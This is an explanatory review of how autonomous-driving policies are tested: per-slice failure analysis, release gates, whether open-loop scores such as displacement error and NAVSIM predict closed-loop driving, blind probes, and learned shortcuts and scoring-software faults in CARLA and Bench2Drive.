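Some pairs are less well matched than the design suggests. For the wall, the blocked road and pedestrians walking in the lane, the familiar route has no obstacle at all, so the drop reflects the difficulty of the task as well as its novelty. The tasks are possible, since a rule-based expert with access to the simulator's data lost less than 2%. However, Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended that expert to handle them. Relative changes can also make small gains by weak policies look large. UniAD's score for steering around unfamiliar obstacles improved by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation.

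### Errors that never reach the score

In one Fail2Drive scenario, a parked car sticks out into the lane at an unusual angle. TF++ and another policy, HiP-AD, both output the objects they detect, so Gerstenecker and colleagues could check their detections. Both often output the standard angle from their training data instead of the car's real angle. In the cases they illustrate, the policies still got past the car, apparently because the wrong angle triggered the usual manoeuvre. A closed-loop test counts this as a success, but the same error could cause a crash with a longer vehicle or a narrower road.

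A later stage can also hide an error by correcting it. UniAD's final path adjustment can fix a bad plan, so the error may not show in the path the car follows. On public roads, the supervising driver often corrects the error, so a low crash rate reflects the performance of the car and driver together. Scoring software can also mask faults.

Sometimes a faulty policy passes a test only because the road is wide or it gets lucky. In a different corridor test, Bulat and colleagues counted 42 clean passes by TFv6, TF++ and BridgeDrive. In 15 of them, the car cleared a barrier by less than the 13 cm that a wing mirror needs, yet those runs scored between 86 and 97. Testers can catch some of these errors by recording clearances and any intermediate outputs, which a monolithic policy doesn't have.

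### Finding slices that nobody listed

The simplest way to keep an average from hiding a fault is to report results per slice. The tester lists the slices in advance and gives each one's failure rate, with an interval, and number of tests. Slices describe the driving situation, not the system's internals, so this works for monolithic policies too. A simulator can label the tests automatically, but a person or another model has to label road recordings. The worst fault may be in a slice that nobody thought to list.

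Slice discovery methods search for such groups automatically. By the traditional definition that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, set out, a group S is an error slice if its mean error exceeds the overall mean by more than a chosen threshold τ:

E[error | S] − E[error] > τ

Some methods use a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, then look for clusters of images with many errors, but the clusters may not correspond to anything a person can name. Others tag every image with attributes and search for combinations with many errors, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly as attributes are added. Zhang and colleagues instead have a language model propose descriptions, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A second model scores how well each object fits the description, from 0 to 1. They keep a description only if errors become more likely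 as the fit improves, because a high error rate in a group may just reflect noise or bad grouping.

This raised Precision@10, which measures how accurate the ten top-ranked results are, from 0.63 to 0.73 on their benchmark. The benchmark uses object detectors, not driving policies. It is also cleaner than a fleet's driving logs, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions outside the known slices with correct ones, which removes the scattered errors that might cause false alarms. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes slices using human-readable concepts that a model has learned. It recovered known failure modes and found new ones, but it requires training an additional model of a special type.

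Driving policies are harder to analyze this way. A detector's error occurs in one image, but a policy may make its mistake seconds before the collision, so someone has to decide which moment to describe. *CorrectAD* (2025) does categorize the failures of an end-to-end planner. Experts describe the causes of a sample of predicted collisions, a language model extracts keywords, and a clustering algorithm groups them into categories. Developers can then see what kinds of failure they have, but not which slices are dangerous. Thirty collisions at night could mean that the planner is bad at night, or that most of the test driving took place at night. To find out which, the tester must also count the night drives that went well.

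### Release gates for each slice

A developer can refuse to release a version that fails in any slice. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes such a rule. Waymo simulates conflicts started by other road users and groups them by the type of conflict and who else is involved. In every group, the driving system must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than a reference model of a driver who is sober and always watching the conflict. Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so a rare group counts as much as a common one. If low sun had its own group under this rule, version 2 could not make up for its failures there with better ordinary driving.

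Averaging can still hide faults inside a group. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, explain that each scenario adds a positive, neutral or negative result to its group's score, so good results can offset a bad one. Waymo therefore uses group scores as one of twelve release criteria. Others cover predicted collision rates, including any regression from earlier releases, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Favarò and colleagues consider both aggregate and event-level measures necessary. This seems right, because a developer that looked only at separate groups could miss a small deterioration across all of them. They wrote the criteria to suit any architecture, including end-to-end policies, but the paper gives no thresholds, so outsiders can't judge from it how strict the criteria are.

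Waymo's published criteria are unusually detailed. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, recommends that a system pass checks on coverage, regressions, data quality and other criteria before it moves to the next stage. The study compiled this list from criteria that different participants reported separately, so any one company may not apply them all.

### Small samples and false alarms

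Dividing the tests into slices leaves few tests in each. After 100,000 km of ordinary test driving, version 2 has covered only about 100 km of low sun. The expected number of failures over that distance is 0.5, so the tester has a 61% chance of seeing none. Simulation helps because the tester can produce as much low sun as needed. Waymo checks whether the scenarios in each group can distinguish faster-reacting versions of the reference driver from slower ones, and adds scenarios to any group where they can't.

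Even deliberately generated tests can produce wide intervals. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) measured how much more often two learned planners failed in generated scenarios than in the originals. When the vehicle ahead braked, the increases were 12 and 17 percentage points, with intervals of 4 to 22 and 3 to 29. When another vehicle cut in, one planner's increase was 4 points, with an interval from −3 to 16, so the test doesn't establish that this planner failed more often in the generated scenarios.

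Noise especially distorts worst-slice metrics, which use the highest failure rate in any slice instead of the average. Suppose a policy fails in 5% of runs in each of 100 slices, and the tester makes 20 runs per slice. There is an 80% chance that at least one slice will show a failure rate of 20% or more. That slice will look like a serious weakness even though the policy is no worse there than elsewhere, and a different slice will probably have the highest rate in the next round of tests.

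Which cases count as the worst also depends on how the tester measures them. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) compared ways of picking out the hardest recorded scenes. One method, a score based on human ratings, was unstable when used to select the worst 3% to 10%. It also gave full marks to three plans judged poor in the study.

Gates have a similar problem with false alarms. If a new version is no different from the old one and the developer tests 100 slices at the usual 5% significance level, about five slices will appear to have changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. Automatic slice discovery can make this worse, because it may try far more than 100 descriptions. The standard correction divides the significance level by the number of slices, here to 0.05%, but detecting a real deterioration then takes more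 data.

It often takes less effort to treat a flagged slice as a suspected fault and retest it on new drives. In 1,000 new kilometres of driving in low sun, version 2 would fail about five times and version 1 probably not at all.

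## Do tests on recorded driving predict how a policy will drive?

Testing a policy on recordings is much faster than retesting a suspected fault on new drives. A developer can run a policy on thousands of recorded moments overnight, using real camera images and putting nobody at risk. Scores from these open-loop tests can separate bad policies from good ones but are much less reliable for choosing among the good ones. A policy that scores nearly as well as a human driver can still fail at ordinary turns.

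### Displacement error

The traditional open-loop score is displacement error, the distance between where the policy plans to be and where the human driver was at the same time. Averaged over the T points of a planned path, it is

(1/T) Σ ‖*pₜ* − *hₜ*‖,

where *pₜ* is the planned position and *hₜ* is the human's. (Many papers call this L2 error. For a network that outputs only steering, testers compare steering angles instead.)

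A policy can have a low displacement error and still drive badly. Each recorded moment starts from a position that a competent driver had reached, so the score doesn't measure how the policy would recover from its own mistakes. The measure also penalises good alternatives to the human's path. For example, a policy that moves out earlier than the human did to pass a parked van gets a worse score, even if its path is just as safe. Yang and colleagues point out that two paths can have similar errors even if the car drives smoothly on one and brakes and accelerates hard for no reason on the other. Averaging also gives a brief error at the critical moment no more weight than a harmless error of the same size.

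Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is driving in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 85 cm on each side. A tester takes 100 recorded moments and compares where two policies plan to be two seconds later with where the human driver was. Policy A is always 20 cm off, alternately to the left and to the right. Policy B matches the human exactly in 90 of the moments, but in the other ten, all in one bend, it is two metres too far out. Both have an average error of 20 cm, but policy A stays in its lane, while policy B puts the side of the car 1.15 metres over the line.

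Squaring the errors before averaging would make policy B's score ten times as bad as policy A's, but a policy that is always 20 cm too far left would have the same squared error as policy A. If that policy repeats the error from each new position, it drifts 10 cm every second and reaches the lane line in under nine seconds.

### Early comparisons with actual driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how closely recorded tests track driving. They trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, varying the network design, the training method and the amount of data, from 0.2 to 80 hours. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then had it attempt 25 trips in a simulated town that was not in its training data. With recordings from one forward camera, the correlation between squared steering error and the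 share of trips completed had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. (They left out the half with the worst errors, which tends to weaken a correlation.)

Two of the networks had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 1 of 25 trips and the other completed 14. In another pair with similar errors, one network drove well and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Much like policy B, the crashing network made one large steering error in a turn, which barely affected its average error.

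Better recordings raised the correlation more than better formulas did. When Codevilla and colleagues added noise to the recorded driving, so that it included recoveries, the correlation rose to 0.54. It rose to 0.77 when they added cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right, which show roughly what a car would see if it were pointing the wrong way. With the forward camera alone, the best formula they tried reached 0.65.

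Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, compared pass and fail verdicts instead. They tested two steering networks trained on real video, Autumn and Chauffeur, on 50 random scenarios generated in a commercial simulator. A network passed offline (in open loop) if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and online (in closed loop) if it kept the car within about a metre of the lane centre.

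| | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 4 | 22 | 0 | 24 |
| Chauffeur | 9 | 17 | 0 | 24 |

The offline and online tests disagreed in 44% of the scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, and in every disagreement the model passed the offline test but failed the online one. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below one degree on every image, but the errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

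Both networks drove badly, so there were few successful drives for the offline test to wrongly fail. The percentages also depend on the chosen thresholds. Still, every scenario with a large offline error also ended in bad driving. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) reported the same pattern in a follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* This suggests that developers can use an offline test to reject a network before running simulations, but not to accept one.

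### Driving without looking

UniAD, VAD and many other end-to-end policies became known partly for their low displacement errors on nuScenes. AD-MLP, a small network that received only the car's own motion and no camera images, later matched the lowest of those errors. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) reported a similar result for a simple network given the car's speed and acceleration.

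*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) explains how this was possible. About 75% of nuScenes scenes involve trivial straight driving, so a network can do well by continuing whatever the car is already doing. Most planners on nuScenes also received a left, right or straight command taken from the end of the human's recorded path, which revealed part of the path they had to predict. Even a recording of the stopped car from earlier would be fairly easy without a camera, because once the human starts to brake, a network that continues the slowdown will match much of the rest of the stop.

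AD-MLP served as a blind probe, a deliberately simple policy that lacks some input. If a test is supposed to measure how well policies respond to traffic, a probe that can't detect traffic should do badly. If it does well, then high scores on that test are not evidence that any policy responds to traffic. The reasoning works in only one direction, because a test that the probe fails may still be a poor test for other reasons. Nor does a successful probe prove that the other policies ignore their cameras. UniAD may use its cameras well, but its displacement error on nuScenes is little evidence of that. (Testers can run blind probes in closed loop too, for example by driving Bench2Drive's routes at constant velocity.)

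### NAVSIM's compromise

NAVSIM keeps the real recordings but replaces displacement error. The policy receives the sensor data up to one recorded moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulator then moves the car along this path on an overhead map, while in the original version everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The policy receives no new images during those four seconds, so this is still an open-loop test. The score for each scene is

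NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12.

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and ½ if it hits a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. TTC is 0 if the car comes within a set time of a collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress relative to a rule-based planner. These metrics therefore don't penalize a safe path for differing from the human driver's.

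Four seconds can be too short for a bad plan to cause a collision, though, so the score depends on which moments the test includes. At 50 km/h, a plan that never brakes for a stopped car 60 metres ahead covers 56 metres and ends just short of it. The plan loses only the TTC term and can still score 7/12, or 58%. If the human driver brakes evenly to a stop, a plan that starts one second later in the recording and also never brakes hits the car and scores zero.

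Dauner and colleagues also filtered out easy scenes. A probe that holds its speed and heading scored 79% before filtering and 22% after it. On the filtered test set, a blind network that received the car's motion and a navigation goal scored 65.6, four sensor-based policies scored between 83.4 and 84.0, and the human scored 94.8. The gap between the blind network and the sensor-based policies is a large improvement on nuScenes, where blind networks were competitive. Dauner and colleagues still warn that a high NAVSIM score does not always mean a high closed-loop score, and recommend testing in CARLA as well.

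In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) present the second version of NAVSIM, which adds a second stage to test recovery. They rendered camera images in advance from positions around the one the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The policy plans again from these positions, and those closer to where its first plan ended count for more. One camera-based policy scored 62.3 on real images from the first stage and 61.0 on rendered versions of them, but only 44.2 on the images from the second stage. Rendering lowered the score only slightly, so most of the drop probably comes from starting away from the human's path.

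Cao and colleagues compared the two-stage score with closed-loop results for 83 planners. The score accounted for about 80% of the variation in those results, while a single-stage score accounted for 70%. However, these planners received the exact positions of other road users and a detailed map instead of camera images, so the comparison does not include perception errors.

### Predicting closed-loop results

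*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for policies tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. For eight methods, the rank correlation between NAVSIM score and Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90, where 1 means that the two rankings agree completely. Displacement error was a much weaker predictor of driving score. Among seven methods, UniAD had the lowest error but the second-lowest driving score. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 for displacement error, though the numbers in their paper give about −0.14. With only seven methods, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

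The correlation of 0.90 depends heavily on the weaker methods. The three with the lowest NAVSIM scores also have the three lowest driving scores on Bench2Drive, in the same order. The rankings disagree only among the top five methods, where the correlation drops to 0.6, which could easily be chance with so few methods. For example, SafeDrive is third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but that explanation is doubtful. They say the Bench2Drive scoring they used reports slow driving separately from the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than the two methods that overtook it in the Bench2Drive ranking.

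NAVSIM's collision term predicted driving scores poorly, with a correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.83 for progress. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little room to distinguish them. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved checkpoints of each of two variants of one policy and found that checkpoints with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop. The paper suggests this may be because the other road users in its open-loop test don't react to the car.

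*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about the leading policies. It uses 269 turns at junctions from three simulators that build photorealistic scenes from real recordings. Four of the policies it tests score between 88.6 and 91.7 on NAVSIM, where the human driver scores 94.5. On NAVSIM's turning scenes, 86% to 95% of these policies' plans succeeded. When the same policies drove turns in closed loop, they passed between 9% and 68% of them, depending on the policy and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100%. In about nine out of ten failed turns, the car did not hit another vehicle, and often it left the road.

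NAVSIM scores did not predict which of the four policies was best at turning either. The policy garage had the lowest NAVSIM score but passed the most turns, 41%, in the one simulator that none of the developers had used to train their policies or report results. The runner-up passed 38%, so the two may be equally good. The choice of simulator matters because policies passed 64% of turns on average in a simulator their developers had used and 36% in other simulators.

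The failures came from small errors that the policies did not correct. When garage planned from the human's positions inside a junction, its plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2% to 3% of frames. When it planned from positions it had reached by driving itself, the share rose to 12%. Gao and colleagues then reran 71 failed turns, rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error, and 36 finished without incident. When they rotated the plans by the same angle in a random direction, only three did. In one simulator, the typical correction was 0.7 degrees, which moves a point ten metres ahead by 12 cm, too little to have much effect on an open-loop score.

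Another possible cause, according to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), is that a plan can lie close to the human's path but be hard for the car's controller to follow. *Lao Siji* (2026) also concludes that near-human NAVSIM scores reflect closed-loop ability only weakly. Small gaps between NAVSIM scores may not mean much. When Dauner and colleagues trained the same network with three different random seeds, its score ranged from 83.3 to 84.4.

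### An audit with blind probes

In August 2026, an audit by Wei, Yu and colleagues, *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found that one configuration of NAVSIM ranked two blind probes above human driving. Neither probe receives any information about other road users. On the 12,146 scenes of the standard test set, Ignore-All, which receives only its own speed and drives straight ahead as if the road were empty, scored 79.6. The other probe, which follows the intended route along the mapped lanes, scored 79.2. A replay of the human's own driving scored 74.0, and PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that is given every road user's position, scored 67.1.

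Wei and colleagues traced the result through the software:

1. NAVSIM discards the speeds in a planned path and estimates them again from the path's points, by solving a system of linear equations.
2. With certain versions of the numerical libraries, the solver gives impossible answers. In one scene where the correct speed was about 12.5 metres per second, it gave −491.
3. The simulator then sends the car far off the road. In a set of 32 scenes, Ignore-All's plans typically ended about 20 metres from the start, but the simulated car ended up about five kilometres away.
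4. The human's recorded path goes through the same calculation, so the human also appears to leave the road in almost every scene.
5. A rule in the second version of NAVSIM cancels a policy's violation if the human committed it too. Nearly all the failures for leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction or leaving the lane therefore became passes.

Cao and colleagues introduced that rule so that a policy wouldn't lose points for briefly entering the opposite lane to get past an obstacle, as a human driver might. They acknowledged that the rule could hide real failures, since humans don't always drive safely.

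The rule changed few of the collision results, because a car kilometres from the road rarely collides with other road users. This probably helped Ignore-All, whose simulated car strayed a median of 68 km from its planned path and failed the collision check in 4.9% of scenes. PDM-Closed's car strayed only about 4 km and failed in 16.7%.

When Wei and colleagues switched off the rule but kept the numerical fault, the human, PDM-Closed and Ignore-All each scored about zero. They then restored the rule and ran a diagnostic that avoids the faulty step by calculating the motion of both the policy and the human directly from the path's points. DiffusionDrive in the table is a learned policy.

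| | Faulty configuration | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Human replay | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 86.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| Route-following probe | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Ignore-All | 79.6 | 13.3 |

On a separate set of 450 scenes, replacing only the solver and leaving the rule on also put Ignore-All last. So the numerical fault caused the wrong ranking, but the rule made the fault hard to spot. Without the rule, anyone who looked would have seen a human score of zero and known something was wrong.

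The finding concerns NAVSIM 2.2 when run with particular library versions on one type of processor and scored in a single stage on the original scenes. Cao and colleagues had already discouraged reporting single-stage scores on that test set and warned that a newer version of the NumPy library could change the results. The official leaderboard for NAVSIM's second version uses both stages, and Wei and colleagues did not test whether the fault affects its rankings. They also can't determine how many published results it affects, because papers rarely list library versions. Some results appear unaffected, such as Gao and colleagues' score of 94.5 for the human driver, which is far above the 74.0 that the fault produced.

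Wei and colleagues recommend that papers report library versions, the share of failures that the rule turns into passes, and scores for both kinds of blind probe. The probes are probably the most useful, since they can expose a fault that nobody thought to look for. Having both kinds also helps readers interpret the scores. In the diagnostic, following the route without responding to traffic earned about 32 points, so a policy that scores 45 may not be responding to traffic at all.

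### What open-loop tests are still good for

Open-loop tests can still reject bad policies with little compute, and they use real sensor data. NAVSIM also gives a deterministic policy the same score every time, whereas Wang and colleagues report that one model's driving score varies by about five points between CARLA runs.

Tests on recorded driving are probably more reliable for comparing versions of one design than for comparing different designs. Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo in which closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell within one family of networks, but not across families. However, Holtz and colleagues tested two versions of one design that had nearly equal displacement errors but very different success rates.

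Open-loop tests are also useful for examining one kind of driving situation at a time. Codevilla and colleagues checked how often three networks chose the same action as the human in real dashboard video. On straight roads the networks were almost identical, at 90.0%, 90.2% and 90.4%. All three did much worse in turns, at 32.4%, 49.3% and 50.7%, and the first was well behind the other two.

A tester worried about stopped cars could do the same by collecting recorded moments from just before a human driver began to brake for one. The human's car isn't slowing yet, so a policy can't succeed by continuing its current motion. If the planned path runs into the stopped car, the tester has found a fault without using a simulator. If the policy plans to slow down in time, the tester still needs a closed-loop test to check whether it also brakes when its own driving has brought it there slightly faster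 or off-centre.

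## Can a policy pass closed-loop tests for the wrong reasons?

A closed-loop test can show that a policy stopped behind a stationary car, but not why. The policy may have used a cue that happens to accompany stationary cars in the simulator, or the test software may have done part of the driving. In both cases, the policy may fail on a road where the cue or the software is missing.

### A light on the dashboard

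*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known illustration, a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to drive from recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

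In the recordings this rule works almost perfectly, because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. But braking causes the light, so when the policy is driving, the light stays off until the policy brakes. Since the policy waits for the light before braking, it never starts to brake for the stopped car. This fault is called causal confusion, which means the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. An open-loop test misses the fault because the human in the recording has already turned the light on by braking.

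The brake light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also ran real experiments on five simple control tasks, including driving a toy car up a hill and playing the Atari game Pong. Some networks received the normal observations, while others also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. All of them learned to predict held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When they had to act for themselves, the networks with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the networks with the extra information played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

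They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and others (not the Wang of the NAVSIM comparison) in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but it needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The spreads around these figures are wide, particularly for collisions.

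The problem still occurs in new designs. *Beyond Planning* (2026) describes a learned controller that received the car's acceleration as an input. Acceleration largely reveals the previous command, so the network could copy that command instead of working out a new one. Each upshift briefly interrupted the engine's torque and reduced the car's acceleration. The network responded to the low reading with a command that kept acceleration low, so the car stayed in that state.

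### Shortcuts that survive a closed-loop test

A policy can earn high scores in closed-loop tests by using shortcuts that work in the simulator, although one that never brakes fails at once. *PlanT 2.0*, a planner that receives object positions instead of camera images, has a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive, but when its developers changed one input at a time, they found that it relied on several shortcuts.

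One study tested a planner on scenes in which the car has to wait for oncoming traffic before passing an obstacle. When the car was rotated by about 10 to 15 degrees and nothing else was changed, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the oncoming traffic was still there. The expert that produced the training data only pulls out when the road is clear, so the planner had learned to treat a turned car as a sign of a clear road. It passes ordinary tests because it usually starts the manoeuvre at the right time. If another car appears after that, the planner may continue anyway.

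At construction sites, the planner reacted to the traffic cones and ignored the large warning sign. When the developers removed the cones, it planned a path into the sign. When they moved the whole site into the opposite lane, it still swerved as if the site were in its own. These experiments are easy with a list of objects and much harder with camera images, so they don't directly test end-to-end policies. But the developers trace most of the faults to the expert and the training data, which many sensor-based policies in CARLA also use.

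Hiding part of the input is an easier experiment for a sensor-based policy. Holtz and colleagues hid the outer fifth on each side of a trained planner's overhead feature map, without retraining the planner. Its driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 66.9 to 71.8, while its average distance from the expert's path stayed at 1.45 metres. The planner was probably misusing some of the hidden information. Retraining it with the same areas hidden and a coarser map raised the score further, to 82.6.

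Some shortcuts arise because the expert that a policy learns to imitate has information the policy lacks. In CARLA, the expert usually reads the positions of other road users from the simulator, so it can brake for a pedestrian whom the policy's cameras can't see. The policy then has to find some other cue that predicts the braking. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) restricted the expert mostly to what the policy could sense and retrained TF++ on the new recordings. TF++'s driving score rose by 11.5 points on routes of about two kilometres, but by only 1.4 points on Bench2Drive, where routes of about 150 metres may give a policy too little time to go wrong.

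### Staying stopped

Cloned policies also tend to stay stopped. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inertia problem. A car waiting at a red light is stationary in hundreds of frames and pulls away in only a few. A network that receives the car's speed can therefore predict the driver's actions well by assuming that a stopped car will stay stopped.

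A failure counted as inertia if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before the time limit. The share of these failures rose as the training data increased from 2 to 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The added recordings were of the same kind, so they contained more waiting but not enough variety for the network to learn what ends a wait.

They partly fixed this by making the network also predict the car's speed from the camera image, so that it would depend less on the speed input. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In moderate traffic it made almost no difference (54% and 56%), and some cars still failed to restart.

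A policy that brakes for a stopped car and then never moves again will still pass any test that ends when its own car comes to rest. To catch this fault, the tester has to move the obstacle away and check that the policy starts driving again.

### Steering toward the next route marker

Imitation-trained policies tend to drift, yet by 2023 the leading CARLA policies completed most of their routes of about 1.5 km without special training in recovery. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) explains why.

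These policies received the position of the next marker along the route, called a target point. Target points were about 30 metres apart on average and lay exactly in the centre of the lane. In training, the expert's path always ran through them, so the policies learned to steer toward the nearest one. This brought the car back to the lane centre at each target point and corrected the errors that had built up.

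To test this, Jaeger and colleagues trained two versions of TransFuser, the predecessor of TF++. One received target points, and the other received only commands such as "turn right at the next junction", which don't reveal where the lane is.

| Navigation input | Route completed | Deviations per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target point | 84% | 0.00 | 39 |
| Command | 56% | 0.86 | 32 |
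| Command, with recovery examples in training | 54% | 0.99 | 35 |

A deviation means that the car took a wrong turn or strayed more than 30 metres from its lane. Each row averages three evaluations of each of three trained networks. The driving scores are too noisy to separate the versions, with standard deviations of up to nine points, but the gap in route completion is large. A simpler, camera-only design showed the same pattern, with route completion of 86% against 50%.

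They then forced the car out of its lane and looked at the planned paths. The policies with target points planned a path to the nearest one. In one case, after the car had been pushed onto the pavement, these policies drove back to the road, while the version with commands got stuck.

The shortcut of heading straight for the next marker is useful when the marker is close but dangerous when it is far away. If the marker lies beyond a bend, the shortcut cuts the corner, and in one night-time scene TransFuser planned a path into the oncoming lane. The road map that TransFuser also outputs was fairly accurate at that moment. A tester who checked only this intermediate output would have concluded that the policy had detected the lane, and would have missed that the planned path did not follow it.

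Ordinary driving data could not have revealed the shortcut, because a car that follows its route correctly also heads for the markers. The expert steered to the same side as the marker 93% of the time, and even TF++, the improved policy from this work, did so 92% of the time.

When a policy uses a map, a high score depends on accurate markers and an accurate estimate of the car's position, and is weak evidence that the policy can follow a lane by sight. Using a map is still legitimate, and a production car may have a good one.

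The bias persisted in later designs. Nguyen and colleagues found that when the marker lay in the next lane, their policy steered hard toward it and ignored the traffic, even in clear weather. They changed how the network processes the marker and also gave it the previous and following markers. Driving scores rose, but so did route deviations, because the car no longer steered sharply back to the route after leaving it, a weakness the old shortcut had hidden.

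### When the test software steers

In these experiments, the policy itself steered toward the markers. In October 2026, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues reported in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's software could steer toward them for the policy.

Bench2Drive's default controller turns a policy's path into steering by calculating one angle toward a point about four metres along that path and another toward the route marker. It uses the marker angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off its intended course. This rule was meant to steady the car on straight roads and help with sudden turn commands, but in some scenarios it replaced the policy's steering in more than half of all frames. It can correct a drift that the policy would not have corrected, and it can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

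Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched off the substitution for UniAD and VAD and reran them on Dev10, a subset of ten Bench2Drive routes. They also ran a blind probe that uses no sensor data, drives at a constant 18 km/h and steers toward the route marker.

| Policy | Set-up | Driving score | Routes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | Default | 48.57 | 2 of 10 |
| UniAD | Default | 53.42 | 3 of 10 |
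| UniAD | Own steering | 19.76 | 0 of 10 |
| UniAD | Own steering, matched navigation | 26.06 | 1 of 10 |
| VAD | Default | 52.37 | 3 of 10 |
| VAD | Own steering | 52.49 | 3 of 10 |
| VAD | Own steering, matched navigation | 59.32 | 3 of 10 |

Under the default controller, UniAD and VAD score about equally well, and neither scores much higher than a car that would drive straight into the stopped car. When each policy does its own steering, their scores differ by 33 points.

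The "matched navigation" rows show scores after a second problem was corrected. In the training data, the marker was typically 4.9 metres ahead of the car. During evaluation it was typically 65 metres ahead for UniAD and 17 metres for VAD, and it jumped forward by tens of metres at a time. The marker's position on the route also determines the left, right or straight command, so commands could change too early. A car might be told "turn right" before the junction and then "straight on" halfway through the turn. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues wrote a route planner that keeps the marker at about the distance used in training, which added six or seven points to each policy's score.

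The ten routes have no reported repeat runs, so some of these differences could be noise. Bulat and colleagues saw identical runs of one route differ by 21.5 points. Even if noise had lowered the scores on all ten routes by that much, the average would have fallen by 21.5 points, but UniAD's fell by 33.7, so the fall is probably real. The five-point gap between UniAD and the constant-speed probe and the gains from matched navigation are much less certain, because different results on a few routes could produce them.

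The size of UniAD's fall may also be specific to these routes. On all 220 routes, with both corrections, UniAD scored 37.6 and VAD 46.2, a much smaller gap than on the subset. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues give no matching scores for the default set-up on the full set, so their conclusion that UniAD's standing is largely an artefact of the software goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The finding also doesn't undermine every Bench2Drive result, since only UniAD and VAD, of the eight models they examined, use the default controller. They did not check whether the other six are affected by mismatched markers.

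### A comfort score for standing still

Bench2Drive also reports a comfort score, which is supposed to measure how smoothly a policy drives. The benchmark divides each drive into one-second segments and checks six quantities in each, such as acceleration, rate of turning and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). A segment counts as comfortable if all six stay within limits based on human driving.

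The comfort limits came from another benchmark, nuPlan, and the conversion introduced several errors. The software assumed 10 measurements a second, but CARLA records 20. It compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates look 57 times too large. It also smoothed the data over too short a period and used turning rate where it needed turning acceleration. As a result, almost every segment in which the car moved counted as uncomfortable, while a stationary car passed every check.

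Suppose a car drives for 30 seconds, gets stuck, and stands still for another 70. Even if it fails the comfort check during every second it moves, it still scores 70% for comfort. A car that drives the whole route just as uncomfortably scores zero.

Across the eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary. UniAD and VAD had the two highest comfort scores, stood still for almost half the time, and had the two lowest driving scores. Without these two, the correlation is still about 0.90.

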